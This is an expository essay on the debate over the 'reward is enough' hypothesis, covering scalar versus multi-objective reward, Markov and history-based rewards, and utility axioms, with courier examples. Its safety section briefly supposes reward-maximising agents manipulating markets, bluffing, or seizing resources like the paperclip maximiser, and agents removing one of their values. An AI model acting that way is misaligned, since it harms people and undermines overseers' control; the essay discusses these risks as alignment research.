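# Do multi-objective critics misread the "reward is enough" hypothesis?

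## Reward, scalar reward and the two hypotheses

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hypothesis about where intelligence comes from: perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve the single purpose of gaining as much reward as possible. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error, reward is a number that arrives at each moment and measures progress towards a goal.

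Later that year, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent creatures pursue many conflicting objectives, and that a machine fit to live among people needs a reward with a separate number for each objective. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply in two ways. They can say that a single number can convey far more than the critics allow, as long as it can be computed from everything that has happened so far. Or they can say that the critics have misread the hypothesis, which concerns how abilities arise and leaves open how to specify what a machine should pursue. Both replies depend on a few definitions.

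### Agents, environments and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Silver and colleagues count only the part that decides as the agent, so a robot's body, including its cameras and motors, belongs to the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds with the next observation. The history is the complete record of observations and actions so far.

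Histories keep growing, so most methods instead use a state, a summary of what the agent needs to know for its next choice. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, gives the example of an Atari video game, where the last four frames and the latest action may be enough. A state is Markov if it and the current action determine the probability of every possible next state, so that knowing more about the past would not improve the prediction. A problem built from such states, with actions and rewards, is a Markov decision process. Chess is nearly one, since the moves that led to a position hardly affect what can happen next. The agent's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, may depend only on the current state or, in the general case, on the whole history.

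The reward in the 2021 paper is "a special scalar observation", where scalar means that it is one number, and it comes from the environment. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, received 0 at every step until the game ended and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. An agent of this kind does not chase the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is a total over time. The total may be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps or an average per step, and very often it is a discounted sum:

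R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 after one step, and about 3.5 after ten steps. Most environments also involve chance, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probability.

A goal can be described more simply as a state of the world to reach, but Sutton finds this description too narrow. It does not cover goals of maintenance, such as keeping a room warm, and it cannot specify how much delay is worth accepting for a more certain result. Summed rewards can do both, which helps explain why economists, control engineers and neuroscientists all use something like them, under names such as payoff, utility or (with the sign reversed) cost.

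*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward Markov if the agent's most recent experience is enough to compute it. A fixed fine for each step on forbidden ground is Markov, as long as the agent observes its position. A fine that doubles with every offence is history-based, because the amount depends on how many offences came before. Designers can often get the same effect with a Markov reward by enriching the state, which means adding a summary of the past to it. Once the state includes a count of offences, the doubling fine depends only on the latest step. The first of the two replies depends on this technique.

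A vector reward gives the agent a list of numbers, one for each objective. These lists eventually have to be compared, usually with a scalarisation, a rule that turns several values into one. The simplest is a weighted sum. The critics use scalarisations too. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that the two approaches differ in where the merging happens. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer merges the objectives beforehand and the agent sees only the result. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives the separate numbers, along with a function that describes what its user values, and merges the numbers itself.

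### A courier with a rule to keep

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a town centre. Delivery is its task, the job that earns it reward. It also has a norm, a standard of conduct it should keep, which is to stay out of the pedestrian zone. The quickest routes cross the zone, so the task and the norm conflict. A vector reward for this robot might be (1, 0) for each parcel delivered and (0, −1) for each entry into the zone. On an ordinary day, the robot has three plans to choose from.

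| Plan | Parcels delivered | Entries into the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 8 | 0 |
| One short cut | 12 | 1 |
| Short cuts all day | 20 | 4 |

The norm has lexical priority over the task if any gain on the norm, however small, outweighs every gain on the task, however large. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only between words that share the first. A robot that ranks plans this way compares entries first and compares parcels only to break ties. It goes the long way round even if a single short cut would bring in a thousand parcels.

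A weighting instead sets an exchange rate between parcels and entries. If each entry subtracts 3 parcels' worth of reward, the plans score 8, 9 and 8, and the robot takes one short cut. If each entry subtracts 5, they score 8, 7 and 0, and the robot goes the long way round, just as the robot with strict priority does. But the two robots agree only on quiet days. Before a holiday, when one short cut might mean 30 parcels, that plan scores 25 even after the penalty of 5, so the robot with the weighting takes the short cut.

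A designer could also set a limit, say one entry a day, and tell the robot to deliver as much as it can within that limit. This is a constrained decision process, in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within bounds. The robot now takes its one short cut every day, since it gains nothing by staying below the limit. A limit of zero looks more like lexical priority, and on the ordinary day both lead to the same plan. They differ when roadworks close the long way round and every remaining plan involves at least one entry. The limit then rules out every plan and gives the robot no way to choose among them, whereas lexical priority still ranks one entry above four. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list constrained and lexicographic goals as separate "goal languages" and rate both as able to express things that Markov reward cannot.

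Strict priority also has an awkward consequence when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that the robot's positioning system fails once in a million trips and sends it into the zone. If the robot ranks plans first by their expected number of entries, then any trip is worse than staying in the depot, however many parcels it would deliver. Few people would want a courier like that. Whether a single reward can express a norm that comes strictly first is therefore a separate question from whether a sensible designer would want the norm to come strictly first.

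### What the two hypotheses claim

The reward hypothesis is the older of the two claims. It comes from Richard Sutton, one of the 2021 paper's four authors, and Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. In Sutton's words, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...".

The reward-is-enough hypothesis makes a different claim. Silver and colleagues write: "Intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward ..." In their examples, a squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead its rivals. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has to tell dirty plates from clean ones, and may even have to persuade children to make less mess.

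The reward hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as maximising some stream of single numbers. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that an agent pursuing one such stream in a rich enough world will need to perceive, remember, plan and communicate, and that this need explains why it has those abilities.

Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two hypotheses. They also make the engineering conjecture that powerful agents which learn by trial and error would in practice become generally intelligent if placed in complex environments. One could accept that reward explains intelligence and still doubt that anyone can build it this way, since they offer no guarantee about how much experience the agents would need.

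The two hypotheses are connected, though. Bowling and colleagues cite the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Anyone who accepts both that definition and the reward hypothesis has a reason to think that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. The 2021 paper also discusses the many goals a scalar reward can represent, including "weighted combinations of objectives", before it turns to abilities, so the critics had some basis for linking the two hypotheses.

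For the courier, the reward hypothesis implies that some stream of single numbers captures the goal of delivering parcels while putting staying out of the zone first, if that counts as a goal. The reward-is-enough hypothesis implies that a courier working in a complex enough town will learn to find its way, read signs and deal with pedestrians, even if its reward counts only parcels. Such a courier might learn exactly where the zone begins and still drive through it whenever that saves time.

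### The exchange since 2021

The disagreement predates the papers. According to Vamplew and colleagues, Sutton responded to a talk they gave in 2015 by saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Only the critics' account of this remark is on record, but it fits what Sutton has published.

*Reward is enough* appeared online on 24 May 2021. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton wrote it as employees of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the critics gave the four researchers' influence as one reason for concern. The twelve critics released their preprint in November. In January 2022 three of them, Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley, presented the safety part of their argument on an online forum about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The journal version, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew,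 Smith and colleagues, 2022), came out on 16 July 2022. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) restated the argument in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* for a conference in London the following summer.

Bowling and colleagues (2023) made the most important later contribution, and they take neither side. They identify the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences, most of them standard axioms from rational choice theory. They state that their subject is Sutton's older hypothesis, not the one from 2021. They nevertheless have close ties to the defenders. Two of the four worked at DeepMind and the other two at the Alberta institute that Sutton advises, and they thank Precup for comments on a draft. Not everyone at DeepMind was satisfied with the reward hypothesis, however. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among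 the field's dogmas. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience, a more confident version of the 2021 engineering conjecture.

Searches found no published reply by the four authors to Vamplew and colleagues, and the critics' 2023 restatement cites none. The defence therefore has to draw on the 2021 paper, later theory, and the authors' talks and teaching. Some of this material is informal. In a conversation published by AIhub, Sutton accepted as "not unfair" the summary that an agent which maximises reward in a general enough setting will become generally intelligent. Taha reports that at a Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas applied the reward hypothesis to morality and suggested that people keep norms such as not littering partly because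 others reward them with approval. Unsigned slides titled *Reward is Enough*, for a course at McGill University, where Precup teaches, describe the paper as "a thought experiment" and include an alternative slogan, "Maybe better: Interaction + Goals are enough".

Singh and Precup co-wrote a 2021 paper, with David Abel as first author, proving that some environments, including ones with only two states, have sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can single out. So at least two of the four defenders know that the narrowest sort of scalar reward has limits, and a defence of their view cannot depend on denying those limits.

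## What the multi-objective critics argue

Vamplew and colleagues make five claims, and a defender can refute one of them without touching the rest:

- A single reward cannot express some utilities. A utility here is a rule for how much a user values each combination of results.
- Some of the abilities that make up intelligence, such as social intelligence, involve several objectives by nature.
- Animals do not have a single reward.
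- An agent that learns from a single reward cannot adapt quickly when priorities change.
- Even if a single reward is enough for general intelligence, it is not enough for aligned general intelligence, the kind that pursues what people want.

### Why no weighting finds the best compromise

The claim about utilities is the oldest of the five. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that merging objectives into one number prevents the agent from finding some good policies. The critics therefore already had an answer when *Reward is enough* (2021) proposed weighted combinations of objectives.

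Suppose the courier now serves two districts. It can spend the whole day in one or divide the day between both, but dividing it means delivering fewer parcels overall because crossing town takes time.

| Plan | Parcels in the north | Parcels in the south | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All day in the north | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All day in the south | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a day in each | 4 | 4 | 4 |

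The town wants the worse-served district to get as many parcels as possible, so the town's utility is the smaller of the two districts' parcel totals. The best plan is therefore to divide the day between the districts.

A weighted sum gives northern parcels a weight w between 0 and 1, and southern parcels a weight of 1 − w. Staying in the north then scores 10w, staying in the south scores 10(1 − w), and dividing the day scores 4 whatever the weights. Since either w or 1 − w must be at least one half, staying in one of the two areas always scores at least 5. No choice of weights therefore leads the courier to divide the day, which is the plan the town prefers.

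A graph with northern parcels on the horizontal axis and southern parcels on the vertical axis shows why. Each plan is a point, and maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line away from the origin, at a slope fixed by the weights, and choosing the last point it touches. The line joining (10, 0) and (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), so (4, 4) lies on the side nearer the origin. Whatever the weights, the sliding line therefore passes (4, 4) before it reaches at least one of the other two points.

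All three plans belong to the Pareto front, the set of policies that no alternative can match on every objective and beat on at least one. Between its two ends, this front bends inwards, towards the origin, and the critics call such a stretch a concave region. If the courier could deliver 6 parcels in each district, the front would bulge outwards and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select the divided day, but a designer would still have to find those weights. In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues report that in their experiments on avoiding side effects, single-objective agents sometimes needed much more tuning than multi-objective ones to reach a safe policy.

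However, the better choice in this example depends on whether the town judges average deliveries or each day separately. If the courier tossed a coin each morning to choose a district, each district would receive 5 parcels a day on average, which is better than 4. A town that cares about these averages should prefer the coin. It is using the scalarised expected return (SER), which averages each objective first and then applies the utility function. But if the parcels contain medicine that people need the same day, the coin is a bad idea, because each day one district gets none. A town that judges each day separately is using the expected scalarised return (ESR), which applies the utility function to each day and then averages the scores. By that measure, the coin scores 0 and the divided day scores 4.

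*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), which nine of the twelve critics co-wrote, includes a general result of this kind. If an agent may choose at random among policies, it can use the policies found with linear weights to construct an optimal policy for any utility that rises with each objective. So the failure of linear weights matters most when every outcome has to be acceptable, or when the agent may not randomise. But even if the town likes the coin toss, a weighted sum with equal weights gives the courier no reason to use it, because going north every day and tossing the coin both score 5.

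Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that other scalar rewards do no better than weighted sums if they are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the latest step. If a scalar Markov reward ranks all policies in the order that a multi-objective rule prescribes, then a weighted sum of the objectives produces the same ranking. No Markov reward can therefore reproduce a rule that weighted sums cannot, such as maximising the smaller of two average totals (unless one objective always has the lower total) or lexical priority (apart from trivial cases).

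The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, good and bad. Skalse and Abate grant that a Markov reward can make any one policy the best if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They use the stricter test because agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so a reward also needs to rank the imperfect ones correctly. A designer who already knows that the courier should divide its day could reward it for keeping to that timetable, but the designer would then have already balanced the two districts. Bowling and colleagues cite similar proofs. The critics are therefore right about Markov rewards, but a history-based reward can recover (4, 4) by giving the courier the smaller of the two totals at the end of the day.

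In the forum post, Vamplew and colleagues anticipate this answer and list its drawbacks. The courier would receive no reward until the evening, and learning from such rare feedback is slow. Its state would have to include the running total for each district. A reward merged in advance also works only if the town judges each day separately rather than by averages. They accept that slow learning does not contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

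Agents that receive vector rewards can also need running totals. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe an environment in which the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and the agent then chooses which of the two rewards to collect next. The utility is again the smaller total. An agent that remembers the first reward always finishes with (4, 4), a utility of 4. An agent that sees only its current state chooses wrongly half the time, so its utility averages 2, even if it receives vector rewards.

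### Abilities, animals and changing priorities

The critics agree with Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward can produce knowledge, learning, imitation and language. Their objections concern perception, social intelligence, generalisation and the more sophisticated uses of language.

On perception, Vamplew and colleagues point out that an animal that stops to study a possible threat loses time, while one that does not may misjudge it. As its eyesight fades, looking takes longer and reveals less, so an animal that used to look carefully before choosing to fight or flee may do better to flee at once. They think an agent with separate rewards for time and accuracy could adjust to this change more easily. The example is not strong, because the animal still wants to survive when fading eyesight changes what looking achieves, and an agent rewarded only for survival would also have a reason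 to flee sooner.

The critics have stronger examples from social life. A competitor must balance its immediate goal against how its actions affect what opponents can do later, and partners with different needs must find terms they all accept. The critics also cite a result from game theory that games with vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own, although ordinary games do have one. Röpke (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*, reports that equilibria do exist in games with vector payoffs under certain assumptions.

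Even without that qualification, the result shows that multi-objective games are a different mathematical problem, not that an agent with one reward will lack social skill. Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment instead of relying on equilibria, and they argue that an agent can do better than equilibrium play by exploiting other players' mistakes.

The critics' example for language is an agent that wants to persuade a partner without losing the partner's trust. They argue that such tact is far more likely to come from several objectives than from one. But a single reward can make trust worth having. Silver and colleagues mention an agent that builds long-term relationships because they help it negotiate for food. The critics' point is more convincing where trust no longer helps the agent get food, since a reward for food alone gives it no reason to deal honestly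 with a partner it will never meet again.

Vamplew and colleagues predict that if vector rewards are as useful as they believe, evolution should have produced creatures that have them. They distinguish evolution, which optimises only for reproductive success, from the animals it has produced, which seek food, water, company and sex and need not have reproduction as a goal. They support this with evidence from psychology and neuroscience. But they concede that if one outer objective led to creatures with many inner ones, an artificial agent with a scalar reward might also develop internal rewards of its own. Their only reply is that it would be more practical to build in the separate objectives from the start.

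The claim about adaptation is that merging rewards limits how well an agent can prepare for changes in priorities. If the town decides that southern parcels matter twice as much as before, a courier that has seen only the merged reward has to learn again from a new one. A courier that receives the two totals separately could have prepared a policy for each of many possible weightings, a technique called multi-policy learning. The critics quote the 2021 paper's description of intelligence as "a flexible ability to achieve goals" and argue that scalar rewards do not allow enough of this flexibility.

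### Why intelligence would not be enough

Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects, to show how much ability a simple reward might produce. The agent might learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools or set up a pebble-collecting company. They present this as a strength of their approach. The critics saw a resemblance to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes every available resource. In both stories, the more abilities the agent acquires in pursuit of its goal, the more harm it can do to everything the goal leaves out.

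Vamplew and colleagues also give a less dramatic case: software agents that trade solar power on behalf of households. An agent rewarded for saving money might learn to manipulate the market or bluff in its bids. Silver and colleagues list bluffing and hiding information among the social skills that an environment may require, so both sides agree that reward maximisation can produce such behaviour, but they disagree about whether to welcome it.

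The critics propose keeping the objectives separate and letting the people responsible decide how to balance them. The engineers of a self-driving car are rarely ethicists or lawyers, and cannot be expected to decide in advance how to weigh travel time and energy use against harm to passengers, pedestrians and animals. A multi-objective agent can learn a range of policies for others to choose from. After an accident, they can see which trade-off the agent made and change it. The agent can also stop and ask for help when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off, such as when a parrot gets loose in an automated factory.

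None of this ensures that the list of objectives is complete. A courier that receives separate numbers for parcels and for entries into the pedestrian zone will still ignore cyclists unless someone adds a number for them. In a forum essay, Smith (one of the twelve critics), Pihlakas and Klassert argue that each objective can guard against the excesses of the others. They also acknowledge three difficulties. The possible combinations multiply with every added objective, so behaviour may be no easier to predict. An agent whose values conflict might have an incentive to remove one of them. Someone also has to set the scales so that no objective dominates the rest.

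A commenter on their essay asked whether the multi-objective approach is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. If V is the vector of values and S is the function that merges them, one could say the agent has the single objective S(V). The commenter saw two advantages that this description leaves out. People can inspect V, and they can change S while the agent is running. Both advantages concern human control more than what a scalar can express.

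### The charge of attacking a straw man

Some readers of the preprint objected that the reward-is-enough hypothesis, as worded, does not say that reward is scalar. Vamplew and colleagues concede this in the forum post but point out that the 2021 paper defines reward as scalar and mentions Sutton's reward hypothesis. They also cite, from memory, Sutton's 2015 remark.

The critics' best evidence is a passage near the end of the 2021 paper, where Silver and colleagues list multi-objective learning among several cases for which researchers formulate a separate goal. They add that solving a specialised problem seldom helps with others, whereas solving the general problem also solves its special cases. The critics reply that Silver and colleagues have this backwards, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues later developed this reply in *Utility-Based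 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) into a framework in which ordinary reinforcement learning is the case with one objective and a utility function that returns its input unchanged.

The two sides mean different things by "general". The critics call vector rewards more general because they include scalar rewards as a special case, while Silver and colleagues call a problem general if it can cover any goal in any environment. If every multi-objective problem with a known utility function could be restated with a scalar reward, vector rewards would not expand the range of goals. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the critics are right that scalar rewards cannot express some utilities.

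The critics were right that the 2021 paper is about scalar reward, but they had to guess how Silver and colleagues meant to combine objectives. They say in the forum post that the paper does not specify this, and they infer a linear sum from the words "weighted combinations". The same sentence of the paper lists "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities" among the things a scalar reward can represent, but Skalse and Abate proved that Markov rewards generally cannot represent these. Either Silver and colleagues claimed too much, or they had in mind a richer kind of scalar reward than the one the critics attacked.

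### From the preprint to the journal article

Vamplew and colleagues revised their case before the journal published it. In the preprint's abstract, they call it "undesirable" to build artificial general intelligence with scalar rewards. In the article's abstract, they call scalar reward "insufficient for the development of human-aligned artificial general intelligence". They also added a sentence to the main text granting, for the sake of argument, that scalar rewards may be enough for general intelligence, but denying that they are enough for "the far more important task" of aligning it.

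The article also contains a concession missing from the preprint. Vamplew and colleagues argue that designers will usually find it easier to specify several objectives than to craft one reward that covers them all. But they observe that the hypothesis is "theoretically focused" and write that such practical considerations "do not constitute an argument against the hypothesis".

This narrows their attack considerably. The work of tuning weights and the difficulty of designing a good reward are reasons not to build machines this way, but they do not show that reward fails to explain intelligence. The alignment claim supposes that scalar reward can produce general intelligence, so it is an objection to the plan to build such an intelligence, not to the hypothesis. The claims about abilities and animals challenge the hypothesis directly. The claims about utilities and adaptation challenge it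 only if intelligence requires utilities that a scalar cannot express, or faster adjustment than a scalar learner can achieve. The critics nevertheless kept their broader conclusion, and Vamplew and colleagues repeated in their 2023 summary that the hypothesis does not provide a sufficient basis for understanding all aspects of natural intelligence.

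## The reply that reward can be defined on richer states or histories

The proofs behind the critics' claim about utilities all concern an agent whose reward is a weighted sum of objectives or depends only on its latest step. The reward-is-enough hypothesis requires neither condition. In the 2021 paper, the reward comes from the environment, which for the courier includes the town hall. A clerk there could record every delivery and consult the full record before sending the next reward. A defender can therefore accept all of these proofs and still hold that a single number can represent what the town wants.

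### Paying for each change in utility

Bowling and colleagues give a general recipe for such a reward. It starts with a utility u, here a function that gives every possible history a number, with higher numbers for better histories. Whenever the agent has a history h and adds a step t to it, the reward is the amount by which that step changes the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Write h₀ for the empty history, h₁ for the history after one step, and so on. After n steps, the agent has received a total of

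[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀)

Each utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel in what is called a telescoping sum. If the empty history has a utility of 0, the total reward equals the utility of the whole history. When outcomes are random, the expected total reward likewise equals the expected utility. An agent that maximises its undiscounted expected return therefore maximises expected utility, whatever the shape of u.

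The courier with two districts needs only a running total for each. If the town pays the smaller total in the evening, as the critics anticipated, dividing the day earns 4 and staying in one district earns 0, so (4, 4) beats the other two plans. The recipe pays the same amount overall but spreads it through the day:

| Parcels so far (north, south) | Smaller total | Reward since the previous row |
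|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | – |
| (4, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 1 |

A southern parcel delivered that afternoon earns 1, but it would earn 0 if the courier had also spent the morning in the south. A reward that depends only on the latest delivery cannot distinguish these cases. If the state includes the totals, the reward depends only on the totals just before and after the latest delivery, so it is Markov again.

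Because this reward scores each day separately, it suits the town that needs medicine daily but not the town that cares about long-run averages.

### Which preferences have a utility

The recipe needs a utility to start from, and not every preference has one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, worked out in the 1940s exactly which preferences do. Their theorem is about preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each possible outcome some probability. For the courier, the outcomes are histories. The preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

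- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the town prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if the town prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
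- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks gambles by their average utility under some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how to find the utilities. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the town is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If a certain (4, 4) is as good to the town as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, then (4, 4) has a utility of 0.7.

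The utility therefore reflects attitudes to risk as well as an order of preference. A town whose utility is the smaller total must consider a guaranteed 4 as good as an even chance of 0 or 8. If it prefers the guaranteed 4, it needs a different u, such as the square root of the smaller total, and the recipe still works.

Bowling and colleagues observe that if a preference satisfies these four axioms, the reward hypothesis holds "trivially" for history-based reward. A front that bends inwards is therefore not enough for the critics to defeat scalar reward. The town that judges each day by its smaller total satisfies all four axioms, even though no weighting makes its favourite plan optimal. The critics need a goal that breaks an axiom, and some of the goals they care about do, including strict priorities and limits on expected totals.

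The axioms are also disputed. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that the independence axiom once led economists to doubt the whole theorem, and they mention philosophical work on values, such as justice and mercy, that may be impossible to compare. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people's choices break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A person who makes inconsistent choices may still have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This distinction means the experiments do not refute the theory, but it does not show that people's goals are consistent.

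### When a Markov reward is enough

In general, the recipe needs a complete memory of the past. Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent and a limited observer may both be unable to compute the reward. They therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to identify the preferences for which a Markov reward is enough.

Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom allows the extra step to shrink the difference in value between the futures by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. It allows no other change. In terms of utility,

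u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A means that t happens first and A follows. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. When γ(t) is 1, it is easy to put into words: someone who faces A or B with equal probability does not mind which of them has the extra step in front.

Their main result, Theorem 4.1, is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ produce its utility through the rule

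u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

with u equal to 0 for the empty history. One half of the proof is short. Let A be any history h, let B be the empty history, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. The equation for the difference then becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the rule. Applying the rule again and again gives the familiar discounted sum, except that the discount may vary from step to step. A γ of 1 throughout gives a plain sum, and a γ of 0 marks the end of an episode, such as a game.

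In the two-district courier example, the town's preference satisfies the first four axioms but breaks the fifth. Let A be a future with four southern parcels and B a future with four northern ones. The smaller district total is 0 in each, so A and B have equal utility. If one northern parcel is added before both, A's utility rises to 1 while B's stays at 0. Multiplying the original difference of 0 by any factor cannot give the new difference of 1, so no Markov reward over single deliveries expresses the town's preference, although a history-based reward does.

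Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already proposed a similar axiom, memorylessness. It says that the past should not affect how an agent compares possible futures from its current state. They proved that such preferences can be represented by two numbers for each transition, a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that comes later. Bowling and colleagues proved that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ may also be greater than 1. They also proved that additivity, a stricter axiom from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's paper, gives an undiscounted sum of rewards.

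A state that contains everything needed to predict the future may still lack something needed to compare futures. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that it should contain both, and so find memorylessness reasonable in a Markov world. The courier is a counterexample. The road south is the same whatever happened in the morning, so a state without the totals can predict every journey perfectly, but whether another southern parcel matters to the town depends on what happened that morning. Many norms also depend on the past, such as paying debts, keeping promises, taking turns and punishing repeat offences more severely. A defender who relies on enriched states needs a state that contains whatever the norm depends on, even if none of it helps with prediction.

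### Cases that memory repairs

The best-known examples of the limits of Markov reward come from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through reward alone. Alice may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind of description, they prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works.

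In their simplest interesting example, there are two states with two actions each. Alice wants Bob to choose opposite actions in the two states, but does not mind which action goes with which state. Suppose Bob visits each state once, and his two actions earn x₁ and x₂ in the first state and y₁ and y₂ in the second. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The general reason, which Skalse and Abate give, is that under a Markov reward, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal.

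Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom. After the first action, Alice wants the second action next, and after the second action she wants the first. Putting the same step before two futures can therefore reverse her preference between them, whereas γ(t) can only shrink a difference or remove it.

Recording Bob's first action in the state fixes this, because Alice can then give him a reward of 1 for choosing the other action next. Bowling and colleagues credit Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, with showing that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the example. The procedure uses what they call a reward bundle, a finite state machine that defines a reward that would otherwise not be Markov. A finite state machine has a fixed number of internal conditions and rules for moving between them, like a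 turnstile that is either locked or open.

Singh and Precup co-wrote both the 2021 paper on the limits and this repair, so two of the four defenders knew the objection and the reply. In the 2021 paper, Abel and colleagues explicitly leave history-based reward to future work. They chose Markov reward because it is standard, because other sciences treat reward as the immediate worth of a situation, and because learning from whole histories may be unrealistic. *On Tasks and Rewards*, a set of slides on McGill University's website, quotes both hypotheses and includes "Markov" among the limiting assumptions of the result.

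The technique is much older than the dispute. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) presents an algorithm that converts a problem with history-based rewards, written in a suitable notation, into an equivalent one with Markov rewards.

The failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal, and the share of failures grew as the policies in a set became less alike. Their paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. A designer could use it to check whether the state needs more memory.

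The critics' own solution is to use a reward with several dimensions. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that a vector Markov reward can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the opposite-actions task, the extra dimensions can replace memory. Let one number count Bob's uses of the first action and another count his uses of the second. Opposite actions give (1, 1) and matching actions give (2, 0) or (0, 2), so Alice only has to require at least one of each. This has the same structure as the courier's choice between (4, 4), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The defender uses a record of what has happened to assign a single reward, while the critic keeps the numbers separate and needs a rule for judging them.

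Memory does not help with every counterexample from Abel and colleagues. In another, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state that he never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so even a reward defined on histories cannot separate them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by defining goals as preferences between histories. It is reasonable to care how the courier would behave in an emergency that never happens, but this concern is not a goal under their definition.

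Attitudes to risk are a harder test. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Its objective is its average total minus a penalty for variance in that total. Suppose the first number is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the penalty is four times the variance. An agent that always adds 1 averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5. An agent that remembers the first number and chooses the opposite always finishes with 1, so it scores 1, which no agent without memory can match.

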